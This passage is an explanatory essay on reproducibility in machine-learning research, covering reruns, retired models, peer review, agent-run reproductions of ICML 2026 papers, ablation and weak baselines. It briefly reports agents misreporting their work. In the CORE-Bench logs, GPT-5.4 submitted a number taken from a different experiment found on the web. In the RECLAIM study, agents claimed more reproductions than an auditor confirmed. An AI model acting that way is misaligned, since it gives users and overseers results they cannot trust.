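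The team reran only five of the study's 85 articles and could not fully reproduce any of them. Five is too few for an accurate rate. If 45% of such studies were fully reproducible, five failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). Nobody reran the other 80, including 16 that the team set aside only because they didn't use OpenAI's models, so it is wrong to summarise the study as "none of 85 papers could be reproduced". There is much stronger evidence that most of these articles lacked what a checker needs to start.

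Some of the reproduction attempts might have got further with help from the original authors, but Angermeir and colleagues deliberately didn't contact them, to keep the attempts independent. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit that did involve authors. An AI agent examined 36 papers, and after human approval, 20 issues were open across ten of them. When the agent reassessed these issues, it recommended closing 15. Authors can often supply a missing file or explain a setting if someone asks while they still have that information.

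The badges were a poor guide to the quality of the files. ACM's "reusable" badge requires complete, working and well-documented files, but about a year after the conferences, eight of the articles that held it didn't meet those requirements. That is roughly half of them (the study's totals imply either 15 or 16). Most of the files hadn't changed since the conferences, so either the reviewers had missed the faults or the software the files relied on had changed.

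### How more sharing and failed reruns fit together

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports much more encouraging results. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. These figures are probably quite accurate, since Gemini's answers on code and data agreed well with those of people who read 160 of the papers.

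Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64% over the same period. They didn't rerun any of the papers. Instead they took success rates from an earlier study, 86% for papers with open code and data and 33% for papers with open data alone, and applied them to each year's totals. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and 27% had only open data:

$$0.64 \times 0.86 + 0.27 \times 0.33 \approx 0.64$$

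The 86% comes from six successes in seven papers, and the 33% from five in fifteen. With only seven papers, the true rate behind the 86% could plausibly be as low as 49%, which would lower the 2024 estimate from 64% to about 40%. The calculation also assumes the rates are the same in every year and at every conference, and it counts papers with private data as not reproducible, though some may be. Coakley and colleagues describe the estimate as highly uncertain, and the growth in sharing is much better established than the growth in reproducibility.

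A paper could count as open without providing everything needed to rerun its experiments. Its code counted as open if the paper mentioned a link, and nobody checked whether the link still worked or what it led to. Its data counted as open if the experiments used a well-known public dataset.

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues looked at what was behind such links. They built AuditOwl, an AI agent that compares a paper with its code, and ran it on 100 randomly chosen experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the five conferences in the larger study. They obtained code for 87 papers. There were only 8 papers for which AuditOwl found the code that produced every result it traced.

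It reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Most were missing code or differences between the paper's description and the code. Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged two incorrect and about ten others trivial.

So most of the reported problems are probably real, but that check can't measure how many problems AuditOwl missed. The results in the other 92 papers aren't necessarily wrong or irreproducible either. A single result without code is enough to exclude a paper from the 8, even if the paper provides everything behind its main claim.

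The two conference studies are therefore compatible, because most authors now release code but most of that code is incomplete. Sharing rates also depend on the field. Among the software-engineering articles that Angermeir and colleagues examined, 41% came with no code or data. Many of the papers that *Frontier Lag* covers are medical studies, which may have produced little code to share.

The percentage of papers that pass also depends on how many items they must include. In 2024, 43% of the conference papers documented at least five of the seven items that Coakley and colleagues looked for, but only 1.7% documented all seven. That is close to the 1.18% of full texts in *Frontier Lag* that disclosed every applicable setting. Requiring every item gives a tiny percentage even when most papers have most of them. If authors included each of six details half the time, independently, only 1.6%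 of papers would have all six ($0.5^6 \approx 0.016$).

Authors are also reporting their settings more often. *Frontier Lag* found that the share of full texts reporting every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in early 2026, but it found no clear improvement in reporting the date.

The seven items in the conference study were code, data, how the authors split the data, pseudocode, hardware, software versions and experimental setup. These cover most of what a checker needs when authors train their own model, because the checker can recreate it from the code and data. If the authors use a closed model, the code contains only a request to the provider, and its usefulness to a checker depends on whether the request specifies a fixed snapshot of the model. Angermeir and colleagues found no fixed snapshot specified in 10 of the 18 promising artefacts they examined.

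## What preprints skip and what peer review checks

Peer reviewers mostly judge the written paper and seldom run the code, so they may not notice that a snapshot name is missing or that a script crashes. Review also takes months, which leaves less time to reproduce the results before the model is retired. A preprint avoids that delay, but nobody has to check it.

### How old the model is when a paper appears

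*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) covers 40 records that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, and counts how many days before each record's appearance the newest model it tested had been released. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. For the one laboratory report, it was 49 days.

If a model lasts 495 days, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, a checker has 100 days left to use it after a typical journal article is published and 439 days after a typical preprint is posted.

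Iacono picked the sample by hand to cover a wide range of tasks, found candidates with an AI-assisted search and did all the coding alone. Every record tested an OpenAI model. The medians describe these 40 records and may not hold for the field. The preprint figure comes from only 14 papers. The journal figure looks realistic, because the average paper that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the biomedical audit by Wolfrath and colleagues appeared when the model was 397 days old.

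Peer review doesn't explain the whole 339-day gap either. The journal articles and preprints are different papers, and some journal authors may have started with older models or needed longer to run their studies. Three of the preprints, all posted on 15 July 2026, used models that were already 455 to 722 days old. One record came out only three days after acceptance, and its newest model was still about 287 days old.

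In 35 of the 40 records, at least one model family already had a newer version when the record appeared. Only three records clearly include reruns of some of their tests on a newer model. This matters most for claims about what AI can currently do. For example, Iacono notes that OpenAI reported scores of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, although the test setups also differed.

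Iacono wrote the paper in two days with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and released it without waiting for peer review. The paper includes the coding for every record, so readers can recalculate the medians or correct a release date without using the model.

### One paper by both routes

OpenScholar is an AI system that answers scientific questions by searching 45 million open-access papers and citing the passages it uses. Akari Asai and colleagues posted the preprint in November 2024, and *Nature* published the reviewed version in February 2026, about fourteen months later. The headline result barely changed. The small version of OpenScholar beat GPT-4o on correctness by 5% in the preprint's abstract and by 6.1% in the *Nature* abstract.

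The models around it had changed much more. GPT-4o was six months old when the preprint came out and nearly 21 months old when the article did. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5, and it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in the same month that *Nature* published the article. In 2024, "better than GPT-4o" meant that OpenScholar was better than one of the strongest models available, but by 2026 OpenAI was phasing that model out.

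Readers of the *Nature* article also have less time to rerun the comparison before GPT-4o leaves OpenAI's API in January 2027, about 11 months compared with almost 26 for readers of the preprint. Readers can keep running OpenScholar itself after that, because Asai and colleagues released its code and weights.

Authors can add newer models during revision, as several journal authors in Iacono's sample did. This makes the paper more current, but the original experiment still depends on the older model.

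### Mathematics that readers checked in public

People can sometimes check a result without using the model that produced it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, based on work by an internal model that outsiders can't use. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

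A mathematician can find a sign error by reading the proof, and software can check a proof written in a formal language. A journal would probably have needed months to review the manuscripts. Releasing them together also made it easier to find which ones relied on the faulty construction.

Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, all because of the same mistake. That figure counts only mistakes that someone found within a day, so it isn't an error rate. Checking one research proof can take an expert days or weeks, so most of the other manuscripts can hardly have been read thoroughly by then.

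### What reviewers have time for

Iversen and colleagues point out that conference reviewers are volunteers and that most don't have time to work through an unfamiliar codebase. Major machine-learning conferences ask authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist but rarely compare the answers with the code.

The number of submissions has also grown faster than the number of qualified reviewers, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago researchers build a tool to help fix peer review*. Overloaded reviewers give less consistent assessments, which makes acceptance more random and encourages authors to submit more papers.

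High review scores don't rule out a serious problem. The paper on min-p, a method for choosing which token a language model writes next, had the 18th-highest score at ICLR 2025, and the conference selected it for a talk. In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) describes a labmate who spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The labmate discovered that almost any such method could look like the best one if the comparison didn't control for how much tuning each method got. A method tested with more settings than the others has more chances of a lucky high score.

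A reviewer could have asked how many settings the authors tried for each method. Rerunning the code with the chosen settings would not have been enough, because the problem lies in how the authors chose them.

Min-p is not an isolated case. *Position* (2025), which calls on machine-learning conferences to open a track for refutations, lists several leading papers that other researchers later contested. One of them, on protecting privacy with condensed datasets, won an outstanding-paper award at ICML 2022.

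### Rerunning two thousand conference papers

Individual cases can't show how common such problems are. In July 2026, two projects had AI agents rerun papers from that year's ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Its reviewers had accepted 6,352 papers, according to *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总* (陈, 2026).

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, ran the larger project with alphaXiv, a site for discussing preprints. Over 19 days, participants chose papers, used coding agents to test the claims, and published logbooks of the results. An automated judge then assessed each logbook.

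Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that the 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, about 35% of those accepted. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. It rated 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced.

These percentages depend heavily on the rules. The project extracted 35,908 claims, about sixteen per paper, so a paper can easily have at least one verified claim. It can also easily get at least one wrong verdict. If the judge labeled a random 1% of true claims false, about 15% of papers with sixteen true claims would have at least one claim labeled false ($1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15$).

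Many of the experiments were also much smaller than the originals. The instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* told agents to run a substantial experiment where possible and label anything much smaller as "toy". A toy test could differ greatly from the paper's experiment. One in a participant's logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, measured whether a model solved more maths problems when given several attempts, as a stand-in for claims about better reasoning. It found no improvement, but it involved none of the training that many papers making such claims study.

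Agents could also replace a closed model with a similar open one if the model was not the paper's own contribution and they recorded the change. This report calls such a test a replication. A "verified" claim may therefore have been tested with a different model from the one in the paper, and the results are weak evidence of how many papers relied on models that were hard to access.

Some claims could be checked without an experiment. In *Falsification logbook*, a participant used only the numbers in a paper on how well language models reason about relationships to reject all six claims from it. One claim was that accuracy fell by 45% as the problems got harder. The participant calculated a fall of 26 percentage points, or 35%. If that arithmetic is right, the paper overstated the drop, but accuracy still fell substantially. The check took a few seconds, and anyone could repeat it even after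 every model in the study had been retired.

The agents also found deeper problems. According to Abid, confirmed findings included a flawed theorem about robustness and a training formula that differed between the paper and the code. In another case, the original experiments were too short to reveal counterexamples to the claim. Several authors confirmed the problems and began to correct their papers.

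Other accusations were wrong. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* reports that the organisers withdrew one after discovering that the agent had compared running times in different units. Independent teams also reached conflicting results on 242 papers, which doesn't always mean that one team made a mistake. In one case, a team rejected the claim after testing a setting at the edge of the allowed range, while another confirmed it after testing values inside the range.

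Participants had reasons to look for both kinds of result. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) lists prizes for the best reproductions and $500 in computing credits for the best falsification or negative result. Because participants also chose their own papers, 12% isn't a reliable estimate of how reproducible the conference's papers are overall.

### Rerunning the conference's top papers

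SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, examined all 168 papers that ICML 2026 selected for talks, known as orals. These were the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. Because SAI examined every oral, its result doesn't depend on which papers volunteers chose. SAI's system downloaded each paper's code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with the published ones.

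SAI sells reviews, so it stands to gain if conference reviewing looks inadequate. Tan's university group has also built an open-source AI reviewing tool, according to the University of Chicago. SAI's interest in the outcome doesn't make the results wrong.

The counts below come from 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. The percentages are calculated from them.

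| | Papers | Share of all orals | Share of completed reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined | 168 | 100% | |
| Had open code | 104 | 61.9% | |
| Rerun completed | 105 | 62.5% | 100% |
| More than 40% of claims reproduced | 34 | 20.2% | 32.4% |
| More than 80% of claims reproduced | 8 | 4.8% | 7.6% |

The article doesn't explain why there is one more completed rerun than papers with open code, but the difference is too small to matter. The choice of denominator matters more, because dividing by 168 counts the 63 papers without a completed rerun as if they had failed one. The fairer figure is 8 of 105.

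Even that figure mixes claims that failed with experiments SAI never finished. Across the completed reruns, the median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced, depending on which papers SAI included. The median rose to between 42% and 50% when SAI left out experiments it hadn't run, had stopped early or couldn't fit on its hardware.

Suppose a paper makes ten claims, and SAI reproduces three, fails to reproduce four and can't test the other three. Its score is 3 out of 10, or 30%, if the untested claims count against it, and 3 out of 7, or 43%, if they don't.

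The widely quoted figure of eight papers passing the 80% mark almost certainly comes from scores that count untested claims. If SAI had left those claims out, the median score would have been at least 42%, so at least half of the 105 papers would have scored above 40%, but only 34 did. More than eight papers might pass if SAI counted only the claims it tested.

Cost was one obstacle to rerunning the papers. SAI estimated that a full rerun would cost a median of about $8,900 per paper at Google Cloud's public prices. The estimate exceeded $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers and was nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive one. No conference can expect a volunteer reviewer to pay that, and a claim may be true even if it is too expensive to test.

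But cost doesn't explain everything, since about half or more of the tested claims in the typical paper still went unconfirmed. SAI often found code that wouldn't run, missing files, incomplete instructions and broken software dependencies, much as Angermeir and colleagues had in software engineering. In other cases the code ran but gave different results. 机器之心 doesn't say how common each problem was, so the share of claims that SAI's results contradicted is unknown.

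The AI agent may also be at fault. In *RECLAIM* (2026), four agents reported success in 128 attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers, but the study's auditor confirmed only 73.

Two of SAI's examples are hard to blame on cost or on mistakes by the agent. One paper said its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% of the released model's parameters had been trained, about eight times as many. Another paper presented reliability scores from an LLM judge, but the released code contained neither that judge nor a script to calculate the scores.

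Four papers depended on models that were no longer available. That is a far smaller share than the one-third of language-technology papers that Dong and colleagues found had used a shut-down model, but SAI checked new papers, in the month of the conference, while Dong and colleagues included papers going back to 2018. Many ICML authors also train their own models. The number of affected papers that used closed models will grow as providers retire more snapshots.

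Most of the papers without open code received none of this scrutiny. If readers compare authors only by failed reruns, those who share their code will look worse than those who don't.

### How other fields compare

Researchers also have trouble reproducing peer-reviewed papers that don't involve AI. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. Starting from the authors' final datasets, the teams fully reproduced 58.2% of the articles and partly reproduced another 32.8%. When they started from the raw data, they fully reproduced only 28.4%.

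The difference comes from the steps between the raw data and the final dataset, such as excluding participants and constructing variables. A reviewer who ran only the final analysis would miss errors in those steps. Similarly, when a paper uses an LLM to label texts, a reviewer can confirm the final table by running the statistics on the saved labels without testing the labeling itself.

In economics, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro used an LLM to check 4,452 published sets of code and data from five journals (*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, 2026). It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, about 78%. One wrong number in an appendix would be enough for an article to be flagged, so this doesn't mean that 78% of the conclusions were wrong.

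These percentages aren't directly comparable with SAI's, because the projects used different standards. A psychologist can often rerun an analysis on a laptop, whereas an ICML paper may require weeks of training on expensive chips. But the percentages show that incomplete code and reporting errors get through review in other fields too, and journals would face these problems even if providers kept every model available forever.

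### A reviewed paper that a preprint corrected

Some errors would remain even if every script ran perfectly. In 2023, researchers at KAIST in South Korea and the University of California, San Diego, published a paper in *Nature Communications* on DeepECtransformer, a model that predicts which chemical reaction an enzyme carries out. They used it to predict functions for 464 genes of the bacterium *E. coli* that had not been labelled with one. They tested three predictions in the laboratory and reported that all three were correct.

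Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist at the University of Florida, had studied one of those three genes, *yciO*, years earlier. In a 2024 preprint, *Limitations of Current Machine-Learning Models in Predicting Enzymatic Functions for Uncharacterized Proteins*, she and her colleagues argued that the model was wrong to predict that *yciO* has the same function as a related gene, *tsaC*. *E. coli* dies without *tsaC* even when it has *yciO*, so *yciO* can't normally do the same job. The activity measured for *yciO* in the laboratory was also thousands of times weaker than that of *tsaC*.

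They also found problems in many of the other predictions. More than a hundred of the supposedly new functions were already in UniProt, a public protein database. In other predictions, the model assigned the same very specific function to many different genes, which is biologically implausible. It also predicted that an *E. coli* gene helps make mycothiol, a molecule that this bacterium doesn't produce.

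Rerunning the code would have given the same predictions, and repeating the laboratory test could have shown the same weak activity. A reviewer needed to know *E. coli* well or compare the predictions with published biology to recognise the mistakes. A journal chooses only a few reviewers, and those chosen for a paper that combines machine learning with microbiology may not include anyone with that knowledge. A preprint gives more specialists a chance to notice the mistakes, but possibly none of them will read it. In this case, the correction first appeared as a preprint, after the reviewed article came out.

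### Which faults each kind of check can find

Reading a paper and running its code reveal different faults, whether the paper is a preprint or a reviewed article.

| Fault | Can a careful reader find it? | Can rerunning the code find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the paper contradict each other | Yes, with arithmetic | Not needed |
| Mistake in a proof | Yes, with enough expertise and time | No |
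| Missing files or broken code | Only by opening the files | Yes |
| The paper describes something different from the code | Only by comparing the two | Often |
| The authors tuned their method more than its rivals | Sometimes, if they report the tuning | Only with new experiments |
| A prediction contradicts known biology | Yes, for a specialist | No |
| A one-off lucky score | Sometimes, if the authors report repeated runs | Yes, if the original model is still available |

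Peer review ensures that at least a few people read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. They are most likely to catch weak reasoning, missing comparisons and claims that go beyond the evidence. A preprint is often open to more readers, who can catch the same faults, but one on an obscure topic may get no careful readers. Neither peer review nor posting a preprint includes rerunning the experiments by default. A preprint mainly gives people who want to rerun them more time before the model becomes unavailable.

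A conference can also rerun code during review. STAI-X 2026, the conference behind the 36-paper audit that involved authors, had its AI agent test the code before publication and kept papers with unresolved problems out of its proceedings. According to *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, the agent checked 133 tables and figures, and 85 of the checks were unsuccessful. In 68 of these, the agent judged that the authors didn't need to act, for example because they had already explained that some data were private or that the full experiment would take too long.

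Three of the 48 successful checks still led to requests for a clarification or repair, even though the numbers matched. Human reviewers eventually closed all 20 issues they had sent to the authors, although some results had still not been fully reproduced.

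## Finding out what caused a reported gain

A new AI system usually differs from the previous one in several ways. The model is newer and has different training data, and the developers may also have rewritten the prompt, improved the scaffold, allowed more computing time or changed how they score answers. The paper then reports a single overall gain, such as a rise from 40% to 70%, and often credits all of it to the change the paper focuses on. Someone who reruns the new system can confirm the 70% and still not know which change produced the gain.

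### Two changes and four measurements

Suppose that only the model and the scaffold changed, and that someone measured all four combinations (the scores are invented):

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 40 | 50 |
| **New model** | 52 | 70 |

Upgrading both the model and the scaffold adds 30 points in total. A team that upgraded the model first would credit 12 points to the model and 18 to the scaffold. A team that upgraded the scaffold first would credit 10 points to the scaffold and 20 to the model. Both calculations are correct, because each upgrade adds 8 more points when the other is already in place.

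They disagree because of the interaction between the two changes:

$$(70 - 50) - (52 - 40) = 8$$

These 8 points appear only when the new model and the new scaffold are used together, perhaps because the old model couldn't make good use of the new tools. One convention is to average over the two orders in which the changes could be made, which gives the model 16 points and the scaffold 14. These shares add up to 30 only because the averaging assigns half of the 8 points to each. Someone running the new model in the old scaffold should still expect a gain of 12 points.

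Papers more often use ablation, which means removing or swapping one part of the finished system to see how far the score falls. In this example, going back to the old model lowers the score by 20 points, and going back to the old scaffold lowers it by 18. These drops add up to 38 points, which is more than the whole gain, because each ablation also removes the interaction.

Now suppose the provider retires the old model before anyone runs it with the new scaffold. The scores 40, 52 and 70 are known, and the missing score is $x$. The interaction is then $58 - x$, the model's average share is $41 - x/2$, and the scaffold's is $x/2 - 11$.

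| If the missing score was | Interaction | Model's share | Scaffold's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 | 21 | 9 |
| 50 | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| 58 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| 64 | −6 | 9 | 21 |

The model contributed more than the scaffold if $x$ was below 52 and less if it was above, but nobody can find out which. We still know that the new model scored 12 points higher than the old one in the old scaffold, and that the new scaffold raises the new model's score by 18 points. The 18-point gain is probably what someone choosing a scaffold today wants to know, but it doesn't settle a paper's claim that most of the progress came from better models.

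If the old model is no longer available, a checker could test the new scaffold with a similar model that is. This works only if the substitute responds to the scaffold as the old model would have.

### Swapping models and scaffolds on CORE-Bench

Models can respond very differently to the same scaffold. In the benchmark CORE-Bench Hard, an AI agent gets the code and data behind a published paper, has to make the code run, and then answers questions about the results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran three models in several scaffolds on a corrected version with 39 tasks.

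| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent (built for this benchmark) | 82.1% | 100% | 51.3% |
| OpenCode (general-purpose) | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| The model developer's own (Claude Code or Codex CLI) | 89.7% | 92.3% | 94.9% |

Opus 4.6 solved seven more tasks than Opus 4.5 with the CORE-Agent scaffold, a gain of 18 points, but only one more with Claude Code and the same number with OpenCode. The ranking of models also depends on the scaffold. Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 49 points with CORE-Agent but solved one fewer task than GPT-5.4 with OpenCode.

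Some comparisons in the grid are confounded because reasoning settings differ between cells. In OpenCode, Opus 4.5 ran with reasoning on and Opus 4.6 with it off, which may have hidden an improvement in the newer model. Both ran without reasoning in CORE-Agent, so the 18-point gain there is easier to trust. The most controlled scaffold comparison is GPT-5.4, which ran at medium effort in both CORE-Agent and Codex CLI and scored 51.3% and 94.9% respectively, a difference of about 44 points.

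Each cell is also a single run. When Nadgir and colleagues changed the number of helper agents that GPT-5.4 could call on in Codex CLI, the score varied between 92.3% and 97.4% with no clear pattern, so a difference of one or two tasks means little. The seven-task gain is harder to attribute to chance. Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so all seven changes were gains. If each change had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all seven would go the same way less than 2% of the time.

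The logs from one task show how a scaffold and a model can interact to produce a wrong answer. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6, using the same scaffold, repaired the links and got the right answer. GPT-5.4 solved the task in both of its other scaffolds. The wrong answer therefore came from both the fault in the scaffold's set-up and the model's failure to fix it, and can't sensibly be attributed to just one of them.

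Equal totals can also hide differences. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of those differences are probably due to chance or the reasoning setting. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that model and scaffold effects are "not cleanly separable". One can still calculate averages over this grid, but they would describe only these three scaffolds, and adding a fourth could change them.

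A gain can also come from the benchmark. The original CORE-Bench Hard had 15 errors, including wrong reference answers and unsolvable tasks, and 20 of its tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. Scores on the original and corrected versions therefore differ partly because the tests differ.

### A "scaffold" step that also changes the model

Few published results come from a grid like this. Gringras and Salahshoor tried to build a similar breakdown from public scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the few benchmarks with enough results to make the attempt possible. They started from the 80.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at its highest reasoning setting and went through nine downgrades, multiplying the score at each step by the fraction they thought would remain. They ended at 9.9%. Four of the steps also involve a change of model:

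| Label of the step | Share of the score that remains | Change of model in the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 90% | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4 |
| Tier (a cheaper model) | 88% | Claude Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Scaffold | 53% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools | 69% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

The step labelled as a scaffold change lowers the score from about 64% to 34%, but it also switches to an older model. When Epoch AI kept the model fixed on this benchmark, changing the scaffold made a difference of at most 15%. Much of the 30-point drop may well be due to the older model, though this isn't proof, because a very poor scaffold could lower the score more than any that Epoch AI compared.

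The label "tools" is even less accurate. The comparison behind that step only replaced Anthropic's model with OpenAI's. It kept the same scaffold and didn't remove any tools.

Gringras and Salahshoor disclose all of these model changes and offer the breakdown as an illustration. Only the first three steps use direct measurements from the benchmark, and the other six are estimates from the nearest public comparisons. Multiplying the steps also assumes they don't interact, which the CORE-Bench grid gives good reason to doubt.

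To isolate the scaffold's effect properly, someone would have to run Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the poorer scaffold or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the better one. Anthropic has retired both models, so outsiders can no longer run either test.

### Gains that disappear in a fair rerun

With open-weight models, researchers can repeat the comparison later. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, did this for small models that solve mathematics problems. Several teams had reported higher scores after further training the same starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, with reinforcement learning.

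The 2024 AIME competition, one of the usual tests, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature moved a model's average by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved it by up to 8. The limit on answer length also affected scores, because a model that reaches it before finishing gets the problem wrong.

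The original papers used temperatures ranging from 0 to 0.7 and based their scores on anywhere from one run to 64, so a gap between two published scores could come from these settings.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested the models with the same software and type of hardware, using the best settings for each model and ten seeds. These are the average scores and standard deviations for some of them:

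| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (the starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but in the rerun, none of their models was significantly better than the starting model.

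DeepScaleR's gain held up. It scored about 8 points higher than the starting model on both exams, and was the only model trained from that starting model to improve robustly across the tests. With ten runs per model, the standard error of the difference on the 2024 exam is about 2.6 points, so lucky seeds are an unlikely explanation. The similar gain on the 2025 exam is evidence that the training had not only fitted the model to the older exam.

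This comparison works as an ablation of the extra training. Both models began with the same weights, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the one without the extra training scored about 8 points lower. That confirms the developers' claim that the training caused the gain, at least for the training as a whole. Further ablations would be needed to show whether the choice of problems, the reward or the length of the training mattered most.

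### How the best of many runs looks like a gain

A change that does nothing can still appear to help if the authors try it several times and report the best result. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For the starting model on the 2024 exam, that gives

$$28.7 + 1.54 \times 4.8 \approx 36.1$$

The best of ten runs of the unchanged model would therefore look like a gain of more than 7 points, nearly as large as the real gain from DeepScaleR. With twenty runs, the apparent gain would be about 9 points.

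A reported gain can be due to chance even when nobody has been dishonest. A team might try ten prompts, keep the one that scores highest and describe it as the improved prompt. If all ten are equally good, that prompt scored highest only by chance. The same goes for scaffolds and training recipes, and the paper may mention only the version that scored highest.

The simplest protection is to choose the winner using one set of runs and report its score from new runs, preferably on different questions. In this example, the average of the new runs would fall back to about 28.7. Once a provider has retired the model, a checker can tell a lucky score from a real gain only if the authors saved every attempt.

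### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

The size of a gain also depends on the baseline, the older or simpler method that authors compare their own with. In the mathematics reruns, a reinforcement-learning method called Oat-Zero raised the raw model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 51.7% to 73.5% on the MATH500 test, a real gain of about 22 points. But Qwen's developers had already released an instruction-tuned version of the same model that scored 74.7%, and Oat-Zero showed no gain over that version.

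McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for this problem in research on fluids in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. Engineers simulate fluids by solving partial differential equations on a grid. This can take a long time, so many teams have trained neural networks to do it faster. The review found 82 articles that compared a network's speed with that of a standard solver, and 76 of them reported that the network was faster.

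McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of these 76 articles (79%) put the standard solver at an unfair disadvantage. They considered the comparison fair in 14 and doubtful in two. The articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements.

One common mistake was to compare the time the network took to produce a rough answer with the time the solver took to produce a very accurate one, often in the same run that had supplied the training data. A standard solver is also faster when its answer can be rough. On a two-dimensional grid, doubling the width of each cell leaves a quarter as many cells and usually allows time steps twice as long, so the run takes about an eighth of the time. Doing this three times makes the solver roughly 500 times faster, so this kind of comparison could show a speedup of hundreds of times between two runs of the same solver.

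The other mistake was to choose a slow solver when much faster ones existed for the same equation. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven of them the standard method beat the network. Four examples:

| Problem | Network's speed in the article | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional fluid flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
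| One-dimensional advection (material carried along by a flow) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation (a simplified model of flow) | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation (used to find pressure) | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

They mostly picked highly cited articles on simple problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. The first row also shows that a method compared with a weak baseline can still be useful, since a sevenfold speed-up is valuable, though much less exciting than a thousandfold one.

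McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that authors leave out unfavourable results. In a random sample of abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 of 232 gave only positive ones, and none gave only negative ones. They then compared the 76 articles in which the network was faster with 60 about physics-informed neural networks, which researchers know to be slower than standard solvers on these problems. The abstract mentioned speed in 61 of the 76 articles (80%) but in only 5 of the 60 (8%), and only 7 of the 60 mentioned it anywhere.

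Some papers of the slower kind may have focused on something other than speed, so the gap doesn't measure concealment exactly. McGreivy and Hakim describe it as evidence, not proof. But three of the 76 articles gave a stronger baseline in the body than in the abstract, which is hard to explain by a difference in aims.

### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

Biologists can turn a gene up or down in a cell, which they call a perturbation, and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are far too many pairs of genes to test every pair, so several teams have built deep-learning models to predict the results. Some of these are foundation models, which are trained on measurements from millions of cells and then adapted to this task.

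Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, a paper in *Nature Methods*, compared seven deep-learning models with some deliberately crude baselines. To predict what happens when a cell has both gene A and gene B turned up, one baseline simply adds the two separate effects:

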